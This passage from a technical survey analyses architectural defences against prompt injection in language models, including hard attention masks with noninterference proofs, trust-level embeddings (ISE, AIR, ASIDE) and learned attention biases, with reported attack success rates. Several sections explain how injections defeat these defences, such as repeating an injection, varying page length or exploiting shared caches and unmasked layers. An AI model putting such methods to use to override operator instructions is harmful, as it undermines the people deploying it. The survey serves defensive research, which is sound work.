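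Stopping the page from reading the system prompt would not prevent an override. The page already can't change the system prompt's vectors, because the system prompt comes first. The two instructions compete at the answer's position, where the softmax divides attention between the system prompt and the page. Suppose that in one head the weights there, before the softmax makes them sum to one, are 3 for the operator's instruction, 6 for the injected one and 1 for everything else. The injected instruction gets 60 per cent of the attention and the operator's gets 30. Masking the system prompt from the page leaves this competition in place, because the answer can still read both instructions. If the mask instead stops the answer from reading the injected instruction, the 6 disappears and the operator's share rises to 75 per cent.

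Blocking the page from reading the instructions above it would have some indirect effect, because an injection that refers to "the instructions above" could no longer pick up their content. But the model reads both texts when it generates the answer, so it can still connect the reference to the instructions.

The mask could even do harm. If the marker that opens a tool result ranks above the page, the page's tokens can't read it, and the model may lose a cue it has learned to use to recognise tool output. The mask also wouldn't keep the system prompt secret, since the answer's tokens can still read the prompt and the model can repeat it. Zhang and colleagues don't restrict what untrusted text can read, for a related reason. They argue that what it reads can affect the output only if a later position is allowed to read the untrusted text and does so.

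Elsewhere in the survey, Wang and colleagues propose an "attention firewall" that would mask heads that attend to malicious instructions in untrusted data, but not heads that extract information. This restricts attention to the untrusted text, which is the direction that can prevent an override. The call to protect system prompts cites this proposal as its motivation, so the reversed wording is probably a slip. Still, a developer who followed that wording literally would block the page's 100,000 reads of the system prompt and let the model read all 2,000 tokens of the page for every word of its answer.

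The firewall is also an attempt to separate facts from instructions at the same level, by masking only some attention heads. This works only to the extent that different heads carry facts and instructions. Any head that can still read the page may carry both, so masking some heads could make an override less likely but could not guarantee noninterference.

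## Blocking attention with hard masks

A hard mask sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity. If it covers every head in every layer, it can guarantee noninterference despite the many indirect routes between tokens in a transformer. But serving software can easily break the conditions the guarantee depends on. Gupta claims such a guarantee for his scheme, Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), but parts of his description are hard to reconcile with the claim.

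### Why no indirect route remains

Suppose the 20-token request comes after the web page, so the causal mask no longer protects the request. To keep the page from affecting the system prompt and the request, the trust mask blocks any token in either from attending to the page. The proof then goes through the model one layer at a time.

Before the first layer, each position's vector depends only on its own token, so the page has no effect on the protected vectors. Now suppose the page has had no effect on them up to some layer. In that layer, each attention head computes this at a protected position i:

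outputᵢ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the value at position j. The page's terms are zero in both sums, since exp(−∞) = 0. All the other terms come from protected positions, which the page hasn't affected. The feed-forward network then works on position i alone, so the page doesn't affect the layer's output at protected positions either. By induction, the same is true of every later layer.

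Information from the page also can't reach a protected position indirectly, through a chain of reads. At some point in the chain, a protected position would have to read an unprotected one, and the mask blocks that read wherever it occurs.

The mask has to act before the softmax. If software zeroes the page's weights afterwards, without rescaling the others, the page's scores still count in the denominator. In the earlier example, the head has weights of 3 for the operator's instruction, 6 for the injected one and 1 for everything else. Zeroing the injected instruction after the softmax leaves the operator's at 30 per cent. The head copies nothing from the injection, but an attacker who rewrites it to raise its weight from 6 to 60 still cuts the operator's share to 3/64, or about 5 per cent. A mask applied before the softmax keeps that share at 75 per cent whatever the attacker writes.

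The proof also covers words the model generates, provided they are labelled correctly. The page can't change the next-word probabilities computed at a protected position, so a word sampled from them can be labelled protected too. But a word sampled at a position that has received information from the page depends on the page. Labelling that word protected breaks the proof's starting assumption that every protected token is independent of the page. This is another case of laundering, and masks in later layers can't undo it.

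The same proof works for more than two levels, because it only requires that no protected position may read anything outside the protected set. With ranked levels and a rule against reading down, the positions at level 1 or above form such a set, as do those at level 2 or above. With set labels, the protected set for a given position is everything that position may read. This set meets the requirement if the order is transitive, since whatever its members may read is already in it. Without transitivity, information can leak in as few as two layers.

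*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) states the result for a simpler mask, called a span veto. Tokens inside a marked span can attend to each other and to earlier text, but tokens outside the span cannot attend to them. His proposition is that replacing the span's content with anything of the same length leaves every vector outside the span bit-for-bit unchanged, provided that the span's position stays fixed and the software is deterministic and blocks every channel out of the span.

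### How serving software can break the guarantee

One unmasked head in one layer breaks the proof. If the request's tokens attend to the page there, their residual stream carries the result through all the remaining layers, and the masks in those layers don't remove it. Blocking 99 per cent of the heads may well reduce an attack's success, but it provides no guarantee.

Cached keys and values must be computed under the same mask as the request that uses them. Suppose a company processes a long document once and caches it for all its staff, although some of them may not see one section. Masking that section when a restricted employee asks a question doesn't protect it, because later cached entries already contain information from it. Russinovich warns that applying user-specific masks to a shared cache silently voids the guarantee. He recommends computing each cache under the same visibility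 rules as the request, or keeping separate caches for groups with different permissions. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), a design that switches off parts of a model for users without permission, also includes stale caches in its threat model, along with batches that mix requests under different policies and missing or malformed permission data. The design treats missing or malformed permission data as a refusal.

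An attacker can also influence the model through the length of a hidden page. If the attacker shortens the page from 2,000 tokens to 1,500, a request that follows it moves from position 2,051 to 1,551, closer to the system prompt. This changes the request's vectors even though the page's words remain hidden. An attacker who can choose any length up to 2,000 tokens has about 11 bits, since 2¹¹ is 2,048, which is very little room for an instruction. Russinovich suggests padding each span to a fixed length, which removes this influence.

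A tokenizer can merge characters from both sides of a segment boundary into a single token, which then belongs to both segments. Russinovich's software keeps the delimiters outside the masked span and checks that no token crosses into it. He also advises developers to escape or randomise the delimiters, because untrusted text that contains a closing delimiter could otherwise end the masked span early.

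Mixture-of-experts models can give untrusted tokens another way to affect trusted ones. These models replace the feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router's choice depends only on the token's own vector, so the choice itself doesn't let one token affect another. But some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so tokens from a page could fill an expert and push a trusted token out. On gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, Russinovich had to replace the routed computation with a dense one to keep the outside vectors identical. That model has 128 experts per layer and normally uses four for each token, so running all of them would take much more compute.

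Many newer models also contain recurrent or linear-attention layers, which carry a fixed-size running summary from one token to the next. Qwen3.5-4B has three of these for every ordinary attention layer. These layers don't compute a score for each pair of positions, so a developer can't block attention by setting scores to minus infinity. Russinovich instead computes the summary a second time, as if the marked span's inputs were absent, and gives that version to the positions outside the span. A scheme with several trust levels might need a separate summary for each level, which would reduce the efficiency that makes these layers attractive.

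Rounding can also spoil an exact comparison. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. The page still has no influence mathematically, but the vectors may differ in their last digits between runs. That could change the output when two candidate words are nearly tied.

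### Four tests of a mask

Since these failures are easy to miss, Russinovich runs four tests on each model, using the software that will serve it. He replaces the marked span with other text of the same length and checks that every vector outside the span is unchanged. He checks that the attention weight from outside the span into it is exactly zero. He runs documents without a marked span and checks that the patched model computes exactly what the original does. Finally, he asks the model about facts that appear only inside the span. The ordinary model recovered 8 of 8, while the model with the veto recovered 0 of 8 and answered "unknown".

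Ten models passed all four tests. They range from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters and include several with recurrent layers.

The replacement test is the most useful of these for finding leaks because it can catch text leaving the span by any route, including ones the developer never thought of. Measuring attention weights can't do that, since a recurrent layer could carry the text out while every attention weight is zero. The replacement test only samples the possible texts, so it supports the proof but can't substitute for it. For example, testing one page against a dozen replacements would not show what happens with a page of a different length.

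The question test used only eight questions, so even with no successes, the true recovery rate could be as high as 31 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Russinovich trained a 120-billion-parameter model to ignore marked text without using a mask, and it also recovered 0 of 8 facts. Someone who can only ask a model questions therefore can't tell whether a mask is blocking the text or the model has just been trained not to reveal it.

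### What a complete block takes away

Russinovich acknowledges that quarantined text is unusable as well as harmless. He notes that deleting unwanted text is simpler than masking it when a single trusted program handles all incoming text. He sees a use for masking where people still need the full document, or where the model should use different parts of it for different requests. A law firm could, for instance, keep one client's papers from influencing work for another. He offers these uses as design arguments and has not tested them in deployment.

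*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) uses this loss of capability as a general argument against masks. Under its theorem, if any position where a model computes its next output gives untrusted text a positive attention weight, that text enters a computation that affects what the model does. According to the proof, a model with zero weight at all of these positions could not respond to its user's input and would be "functionally useless".

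That conclusion depends on counting the user's input as untrusted. If only the web page is untrusted, a fully masked model can still answer from the system prompt and the request, so it is useless only for tasks that need the page. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between parts of a model's output, though a developer might want to protect only some of them.

For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to email Maria a summary of a web page. The application could create the email's fields itself, giving the address the user's trust level and the body the page's trust level. While the model fills in the address, a mask that blocks attention to less trusted text limits it to the system prompt and the user's request, so the page can't change where the email goes. The model can attend to everything when it writes the body, so an injection in the page could still add an attacker's link there.

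The application would have to open the email's fields itself, because otherwise a model that had read the page could decide whether to send an email. This arrangement also fails when the address is on the page, as it would be if the user asked the assistant to write to a restaurant. Someone would then have to endorse the address. The model might also write badly with part of its context missing, because nobody trained it to write that way.

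### A forerunner that isolated training data

In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023), Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues applied noninterference to training data, before anyone had applied it to segments of a prompt. They consider a company that wants to train a coding assistant on all its repositories, although each engineer may see only some of them. Training on everything could leak restricted code, while training only on what everyone may see would leave out most of the data. Training a separate model for every possible set of permissions would require up to 2ᵐ models for m repositories.

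Their design trains one small module, or expert, on each repository or other security domain, so a domain's data affects only that expert. When an engineer sends a request, a gating function picks the most relevant experts the engineer may use, and the system combines them. Formally, if two training sets contain the same data for the permitted domains, they must produce the same probabilities for every output, including the point at which the model stops writing.

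The gating function has to meet that requirement too. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model trains its router on all the data, so its choice of expert could reveal something about restricted domains. Tiwari and colleagues designed gating functions that use only information from permitted domains. They tested the system with the older language models GPT-2 and OPT on Reddit and GitHub data. Compared with training only on public data, the system improved perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by 38 per cent on Reddit and by 44 to 62 per cent on code. It added at most 1.9 per cent to response time when the experts ran in parallel.

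For text retrieved into the prompt, they consider ordinary access control largely sufficient, because an application can leave out documents the user isn't allowed to see. This protects secrets but doesn't stop prompt injection, because the user is allowed to see the malicious page and often needs its content. CIV tries to protect the model while keeping the page in the context.

### Contextual Integrity Verification

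Gupta presented CIV in August 2025 as a patch that can be added to existing models without retraining, and demonstrated it on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It combines the signed labels described earlier with a hard mask applied before the softmax. An optional gate shrinks some tokens' feed-forward and residual updates. Trust labels for generated text follow the low-water-mark rule. Gupta claims a deterministic guarantee that lower-trust tokens cannot influence the vectors at higher-trust positions.

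In the reported tests, no attack succeeded on Elite-Attack or SoK-246, two test sets that draw on published classifications of injection techniques. On harmless tasks, the output had 93.1 per cent token similarity to the original model's, meaning that most of the wording matched, and perplexity was no worse. The main drawback was a 109 per cent increase in latency.

The guarantee requires that higher-trust tokens cannot read lower-trust ones, but the paper's mask blocks only the reverse. If the page comes before the request, the request can read every token of the page, so the guarantee fails.

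A test could easily miss the error. When a prompt runs from most to least trusted, the causal mask alone stops more trusted tokens from attending to less trusted ones, whichever direction CIV's mask blocks.

The rule for generated text makes the mask harder to understand. An answer that draws on a web page gets the page's level, and the printed mask blocks that level from attending to the request. If the marker that opens the answer has the same label and the mask covers every layer, the layer-by-layer proof shows that nothing in the request can affect the answer. The user could ask for a summary, a translation or a poem and get the same output. Such a model would be unlikely to match the original's wording.

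Perhaps the formula is a misprint and the code stops tokens from attending to less trusted ones. Russinovich seems to understand CIV this way, since he writes that it "keeps generation reading untrusted text". The guarantee could then be true but would cover only the vectors of the more trusted segments. The answer's tokens, which have the lowest trust level, could attend to the injected instruction as freely as before. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the model's output as trusted, but this risks laundering.

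So neither direction of the mask easily explains both main results. With the printed mask, the answer shouldn't be able to depend on the question, and with the reverse mask, the guarantee doesn't explain why every attack failed.

The composition of the tests might explain some of this. If the harmless tasks contained only a system prompt and a user request, the answer would take the user's level and could attend to the whole request even under the printed mask. It would lose only the system prompt, so 93.1 per cent similarity would be plausible. Attacks would also fail if the model couldn't read the question and produced nonsense, and similarity measured on simpler prompts would not reveal this. The harmless tasks also fall into only ten categories, which is weak evidence for a claim about utility.

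Gupta describes patching 20 decoder layers of Llama-3-8B, but that model has 32. If the figure is accurate, 12 layers, with 32 heads in each, are left unmasked, and the proof doesn't apply in either direction. This could help explain why the patched model still worked, since the answer could attend to the question in the unmasked layers. A request placed after a hostile page could also attend to the page in those layers.

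The optional gate is hard to interpret too. It multiplies a token's updates by 0.8ⁿ, with a floor of 0.01. If n is the number of higher-trust tokens in the context, the gate reaches its floor at 21 of them, because 0.8²⁰ is about 0.0115 and 0.8²¹ about 0.0092. In the web-page example, the 50-token system prompt alone would reduce every update in both the user's request and the page to 1 per cent of its normal size. A model not retrained for this would probably fail at ordinary tasks.

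If n instead counts trust levels, CIV's five levels allow at most four steps, so the gate could never fall below 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The gate would then be much milder, and the floor would never apply. The gate adds nothing to the proof under either reading, because the feed-forward network doesn't move information between positions, and shrinking an update to 1 per cent still leaves some of it.

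Gupta's 7.1 per cent attack success rate without signatures also needs an explanation. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a comparable experiment on a system that labels the sources of the values in an agent's tool calls and keeps a trusted record of them. Removing the signatures did not affect attacks within the system, because the software could check its own record. It mattered only when a forged label reached a remote verifier without that record. When the record was removed instead, an attacker could substitute a genuine label from an unrelated tool, because that label's signature was valid.

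By that logic, signatures should make no difference against an attacker who can only write text, as long as the same server assigns and uses the labels. The 7.1 per cent might mean that CIV's unsigned version took labels from somewhere an attacker could reach, or that it differed in some other way.

The extra latency probably has more than one cause. A modern processor computes a short HMAC in microseconds, so signing the example's 2,070 tokens once should take a small fraction of a second, far less than the 4.8 seconds that CIV added to each response. Checking every token again for each generated word would take much longer. A custom mask can also keep a model from using the fastest attention software, and better cryptographic code would not fix that.

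Later work has paid CIV little attention. Wang and colleagues still listed attention masking as a future direction in February 2026. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues discuss CIV when they review related work. Russinovich mentions it in one sentence, where he also notes that it offers no bit-for-bit guarantee.

It isn't clear from the paper's text which mask Gupta's experiments used, but the code could show it, since he released a reference implementation, a certification tool and the Elite-Attack prompts. A good first check would be Russinovich's replacement test, with the page placed before the request. The tester would swap the page for other text of the same length and compare the request's vectors layer by layer. If the mask completely blocked reading down, the vectors would be identical at every layer. With the printed mask they could differ starting at the first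 layer, and with a correct mask on only 20 layers they could differ starting at the first unmasked layer.

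## Marking trust levels in token representations

A hard mask prevents an injected instruction from influencing the answer by blocking the whole page that contains it. Some researchers instead leave attention unrestricted and encode each token's trust level in the vector that represents it. The model can then read the whole page, and training teaches it to use text marked as untrusted without following instructions in it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as having instructions determine which function the model computes, with data as the input to that function.

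Ordinary role markers show where each segment begins, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that only a few tokens carry this information, so it may weaken over a long document. In the web-page example, the last word of the page is 2,000 tokens away from the marker that opened it. They also warn that text can contain imitation markers. These can't change a mark that the application sets based on the text's source.

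### A vector added at the input

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) learns one vector for each level and adds it to the embedding of every token at that level:

xᵢ = E[tᵢ] + M[hᵢ]

Here E[tᵢ] is the ordinary embedding of the token at position i, hᵢ is that token's trust level, and M[hᵢ] is the vector for that level. The four default levels are system, user, data and the model's own output. For Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, M adds only 16,384 parameters. The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that marks which of two passages each token belongs to.

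The mark can change attention without blocking it. Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of position, a head in the first layer computes a marked token's key as W(E[tⱼ] + m) = kⱼ + Wm, where W is the head's key matrix and m is the mark. The score becomes

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + (qᵢ · Wm) / √d

For a given query, the second term is the same for every token in the page. Training could make it strongly negative in heads that pick out instructions and leave it near zero in heads that copy facts. The model could then use the page's content while giving little weight to its commands. But the term is always finite, so the page's attention weight never reaches zero. The attention formula doesn't change, so serving software can keep using its fastest attention code.

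Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with model answers, and tested it on 208 prompts whose data contained an instruction to print "hacked". When the training data contained no attacks, four attacks had an average success rate of 49.4 per cent with special delimiter tokens alone and 33.7 per cent with ISE added. The success rate of the strongest attack, which fakes a finished answer and then a new request from the user, fell from 92.8 to 59.6 per cent.

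When the training data included injections, delimiters alone stopped 99 per cent of these attacks. ISE helped more when the attacker placed the injection at both the start and the end of the data, which the training examples had not covered. It cut the success rate of that attack from 17.1 to 9.7 per cent. ISE barely changed utility. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate went from 72.7 per cent without ISE to 72.1 per cent with it after clean training, and from 72.3 to 73.8 per cent after training with attacks.

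But ISE helped only when combined with the delimiters. Over a wider set of 17 attacks, the average attack success rate against the cleanly trained model was about 75 per cent with ISE alone, with delimiters alone or with neither, and 49 per cent with both.

A second set of experiments used Llama-3-8B and UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations. To test whether the model relies on the mark, the researchers gave the data the user's vector and changed nothing else. Attacks that only append an instruction succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time without ISE, 17.8 per cent with it, and 23.6 per cent with ISE and the wrong vector, so about two-thirds of the improvement remained. Perhaps training with ISE also taught the model to make better use of the role markers, which were still there. When the training data included attacks, the wrong vector had a larger effect, raising success from 13.0 to 23.1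 per cent, above the 16.4 per cent for the model without ISE.

Wrong labels can also make the model less useful. Giving the system prompt the user's vector cut the AlpacaEval win rate by 12 to 15 points, more than leaving out the system prompt did.

### A mark at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suggest that a mark added only at the input loses force as it passes through the layers. They offer this as a hypothesis, but the structure of a transformer makes it plausible. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so after L layers the vector at a position is

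E[tᵢ] + m + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L

The mark m stays in this sum unless an update cancels it, but it becomes a smaller part of the total. Most models rescale the vector to a standard size before each layer uses it. If the mark has length 1 and the whole vector grows from length 5 to length 50, the mark's relative size falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. Later layers would then receive a weaker mark, and other updates in the same direction could obscure it.

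The mark can fade without its information being lost, because an early layer could use it to compute a more lasting feature, such as "this is a quoted command". Zverev and colleagues tested how much information about the source survives by training a linear classifier on each layer's vectors in Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the prompts, the data was itself an instruction, so the classifier couldn't rely on wording alone. With ISE, the classifier was perfectly accurate on the embeddings, but in later layers its accuracy fell to roughly its accuracy on a model without ISE. By then, the model without ISE had worked out much of the distinction from context, so some information about the source remained in the later layers, but the mark no longer gave an advantage.

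Augmented Intermediate Representations (AIR), the method that Kariyappa and Suh propose, renews the mark at every layer:

xᵢ′(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ) + M_ℓ[hᵢ]

Here xᵢ(ℓ) is the vector entering layer ℓ, and M_ℓ is that layer's own table of learned vectors. Each layer therefore receives a fresh mark, and training can fit the mark's size and direction to that layer. The model adds one more mark after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three levels, the marks take 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra parameters, about 0.005 per cent of the model. The researchers compare AIR to the shift in position encoding from adding position at the input to applying it in every layer's attention.

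The size of the mark mattered. AIR worked poorly on Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers made AIR's starting vectors five times larger, because that model's internal vectors are much longer than Llama's. They made the same change to ISE on that model to keep the comparison fair.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on clean Alpaca data, then on versions with injected instructions. For the second round they tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to produce the correct answer, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it to prefer the correct answer over the one the injection asks for.

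Fixed attacks revealed little, since even models without the second round followed at most 3.8 per cent of them. The researchers also used GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to improve a string of tokens step by step. They placed a 100-token string before the injected instruction and optimised it for 50 steps against the SFT models and 200 against the DPO models. Without a defence, GCG succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time on the smallest model and 99.5 per cent on the other two.

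| Model and second round of training | GCG success with delimiters | With ISE | With AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

AIR had the lowest attack success rate in every row. The reduction in the last row is only 1.4 times, from 4.0 to 2.8 per cent, which is below the range of 1.6 to 9.2 times claimed in the abstract. The attacker's loss was falling as the optimisation went on, so a longer attack might well have succeeded more often, especially against the SFT models, where the attack ran for 50 steps.

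AIR mostly preserved the win rate on AlpacaEval. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, which lost 4.2 per cent compared with the model trained only on clean data. On another test of whether models follow legitimate instructions, AIR with SFT sometimes scored below that baseline, while AIR with DPO gave the best balance of utility and resistance to injections.

### Rotating the data

ASIDE marks only the input, as ISE does, but it changes the embedding more drastically. It leaves instruction tokens alone and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

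xᵢ = E[tᵢ] for instructions, and xᵢ = R E[tᵢ] for data

The rotation R splits a vector's entries into pairs and turns each pair (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). Suppose embeddings had only two entries and the embedding of "delete" were (3, 1). In the user's request it would stay (3, 1), but in a web page it would become (−1, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are perpendicular, since 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same cancellation happens in every pair of a longer vector, so each token's embedding is perpendicular to its rotated copy.

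Rotation also preserves the relations between words in the page. If "delete" is (3, 1) and "erase" is (2, 2), their dot product is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Rotation turns them into (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), whose dot product is still 8. Adding a mark of (1, 1) to both words instead gives (4, 2) and (3, 3), which raises the dot product to 18 and leaves "delete" pointing in almost the same direction as before.

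R is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model has to be trained to process rotated token representations. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on a version of Alpaca with no attacks. They tried eight angles on Qwen3-8B, and 90 degrees gave the best separation. A 180-degree rotation did worse, perhaps because it only flips a vector's sign and leaves it on the same line.

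The model might learn to undo the rotation in its first few layers, so the researchers compared its vectors at the last position with those of an ordinary model given the same prompt. With ASIDE, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, rose from near 0 to 0.8 by the eighth layer and ended at about 0.7. With ISE, it passed 0.9. In the later layers, the linear classifier also distinguished instructions from data more accurately with ASIDE than with any other model, so the rotation seems to last better than ISE's added vector.

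The main measure, the SEP score, tests whether a model obeys an unrelated instruction, called a probe. Of the probes the model obeys when they are in the instructions, the score is the percentage it doesn't obey when they are in the data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 points higher than an ordinary model with delimiters and a prompt explaining them. Qwen3-8B rose from 45.3 to 71.4 per cent, so it still obeyed more than a quarter of those probes in the data.

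The results on attacks varied much more between models. Each pair of figures in the table shows the ordinary model first and ASIDE second. BIPIA places instructions in material such as emails and web pages, and StruQ contains the "hacked" attacks.

| Model | BIPIA text, attack success | StruQ, injection at the end | StruQ, injection at both ends | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.0 → 4.8% | 44.3 → 43.7% | 45.3 → 50.2% | 80.3 → 78.2% |
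| Llama 2 13B | 15.8 → 3.0% | 45.3 → 31.4% | 54.6 → 51.2% | 81.3 → 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 → 4.1% | 43.3 → 41.3% | 50.5 → 47.3% | 89.3 → 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.3 → 14.5% | 60.3 → 34.7% | 50.2 → 49.0% | 85.3 → 83.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.2 → 2.8% | 47.0 → 8.1% | 45.3 → 7.6% | 76.3 → 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.1 → 0.5% | 33.4 → 9.6% | 24.3 → 10.8% | 44.3 → 45.4% |

With injections at both ends, average attack success fell from 45 to 36 per cent, but almost all of the drop came from Qwen3 and Mistral. The other four models averaged 50.2 per cent before and 49.4 after. Mistral's improvement is also hard to interpret, because with ASIDE it followed only 25.3 per cent of the probes placed in its legitimate instructions, down from 45.0. Some of its resistance to attacks may come from following added instructions less often in general. The researchers attribute Mistral's lower score on these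 probes to a brittle test, and its steady AlpacaEval score gives that explanation some support. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same test also fell, from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent.

When the researchers gave each probe's tokens their unrotated embeddings and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model followed almost twice as many probes. This is better evidence that the rotation itself has an effect.

ISE had little effect in these experiments. On Llama 2 13B with the same four attacks, it reduced average attack success by about one point, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported a reduction of almost 16 points on that model. Both groups used delimiters and attack-free training data, but their delimiters and reference answers differed. If details like these decide whether ISE works, a developer would need to retest it on each new model and template. Neither Kariyappa and Suh nor Zverev and colleagues compared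 AIR with ASIDE.

### What a learned mark leaves open

None of these methods closes a path, so all of them would fail Russinovich's replacement test. Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge that AIR gives no formal guarantee. The impossibility argument in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* assumes that instructions and data share one vector space. It still applies to rotation, because rotated embeddings remain in that space.

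The formulas don't rank the levels either, so the model has to learn the order from examples. ISE's table holds four vectors, and nothing in it places the system's vector above the data's. AIR nominally ranks the model's own responses below data, but its training attacks only included conflicts between data and instructions, so the model had no examples from which to learn that responses rank lower than data.

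A model can also learn to identify roles by cues other than the mark. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuned models often relied on the type of task or closeness to the start of the text. Changing the position numbers that the model receives for each token reduced this reliance. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), when a text's style conflicts with its role tags, the style affects the model's internal representation more than the tags do, so the model represents an injection that sounds like the user as the user's text. A mark on every token may be harder to override than tags at a segment's edges, but the model still combines it with the attacker's wording.

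Wu and colleagues found that ISE had almost no benefit against jailbreaks adapted to the model, which succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time with or without it. They hadn't expected it to help, because they hadn't trained the model to resist such attacks.

Marking tokens wouldn't help in Girrens and Wang's invoice example, even if the model always obeyed the mark, because there is no planted command to ignore. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with controls outside the model, such as those of Costa and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues instead add a restriction inside the model, pairing an embedding for each token's origin with a penalty on attention between levels.

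## Weakening attention with learned biases and gates

A finite penalty subtracts a fixed amount from chosen attention scores, which reduces the web page's influence on the answer without eliminating it. Zhang and colleagues apply the same penalties in every attention head. Shilov and colleagues train separate penalties for each head, in a design they call Heads of Security.

### The arithmetic of a gate

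Before normalisation, the softmax gives a score sᵢⱼ the weight exp(sᵢⱼ). Adding log g to the score changes this to

exp(sᵢⱼ + log g) = g · exp(sᵢⱼ)

so the bias acts as a gate that multiplies the weight by g. A gate of 0.1 is the same as a bias of about −2.3, and a bias of −5 is the same as a gate of about 0.0067.

Suppose that, in one head, all 70 trusted tokens and all N page tokens have equal scores when the model starts its answer. The page then gets Ng / (70 + Ng) of the attention.

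| Bias on the page | Share of a 2,000-token page | Share of a 20,000-token page |
|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 99.7% |
| −2.3 (g = 0.1) | 74% | 97% |
| −5 | 16% | 66% |

The effect of a finite penalty therefore depends on the page's length. Holding the longer page to 16 per cent would require a bias of −7.3, because log 10 is about 2.3. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves more generally that if scores are bounded, as they are in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the weight on any one token shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens grows. So in any head that reads the whole context, a fixed number of trusted tokens will lose nearly all the attention to a long enough page, whatever the gate.

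*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one remedy for diluted attention, which is to multiply all scores by a multiple of log N so that the gaps between them widen as the context grows. A trust penalty could also grow with the logarithm of the page's length. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shilov and colleagues do this, and both trained on fairly short texts, with limits between 768 and 4,096 tokens.

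An attacker controls the length of the injection as well as its wording. With equal attention scores and a bias of −5, a 20-token injection gets less than 1 per cent of the attention weight of the user's 20-token request. Repeating the injection 100 times raises this to 67 per cent. Wording that raises the injection's scores by 5 points cancels the bias.

### Boosting attention and editing values

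Earlier researchers used the same arithmetic to make models follow instructions. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding a constant to the attention scores of instruction tokens. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so adding 5 to the instruction tokens' scores is equivalent to subtracting 5 from all the other scores.

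In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) change the cached values instead. Their method, V-Steer, finds attention heads in which a lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the next word than a higher-ranked one. In those heads, it enlarges the value vectors of the higher-ranked instruction and shrinks those of the lower-ranked one. On one test of conflicting instructions, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the system prompt from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent. The software must first identify the two conflicting passages.

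Shrinking an injected instruction's values reduces its contribution but, unlike gating its attention weight, doesn't increase the operator's share of attention. The earlier head had weights of 3 for the operator's instruction, 6 for the injected one and 1 for everything else. A gate of 0.1 on the injection cuts its share from 60 to 13 per cent and raises the operator's from 30 to 65. Multiplying the injection's values by 0.1 instead cuts its contribution to the equivalent of 6 per cent, but the operator's share stays at 30. An attacker who raises the injection's weight can still crowd out the operator's instruction, unless the boost to the operator's values makes up for it.

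Zeng and colleagues edit values partly for speed. They report that changing attention directly can make a model up to 2.4 times slower, because the software has to build the full matrix of attention weights. A bias that depends only on two trust levels shouldn't require this. A developer could append one entry per level to every query and key. The key's added entries would be 1 for its own level and 0 for the others, and the query's would be the biases for the reader's level, multiplied by √d. The ordinary scaled dot product would then include the bias.

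### Sixteen numbers for the whole model

Zhang and colleagues add a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its origin, much as ISE does, and multiply it by a learned scale that starts at 0.1. Their main restriction is a 4-by-4 matrix B, with one entry for each pair of rings:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B[rᵢ, rⱼ]

Here rᵢ is the ring of the attending token, and rⱼ is the ring of the token it attends to. Every head in every layer uses the same 16 numbers. At the start of the second stage of training, the two penalised entries described earlier are −δ and the other 14 are zero.

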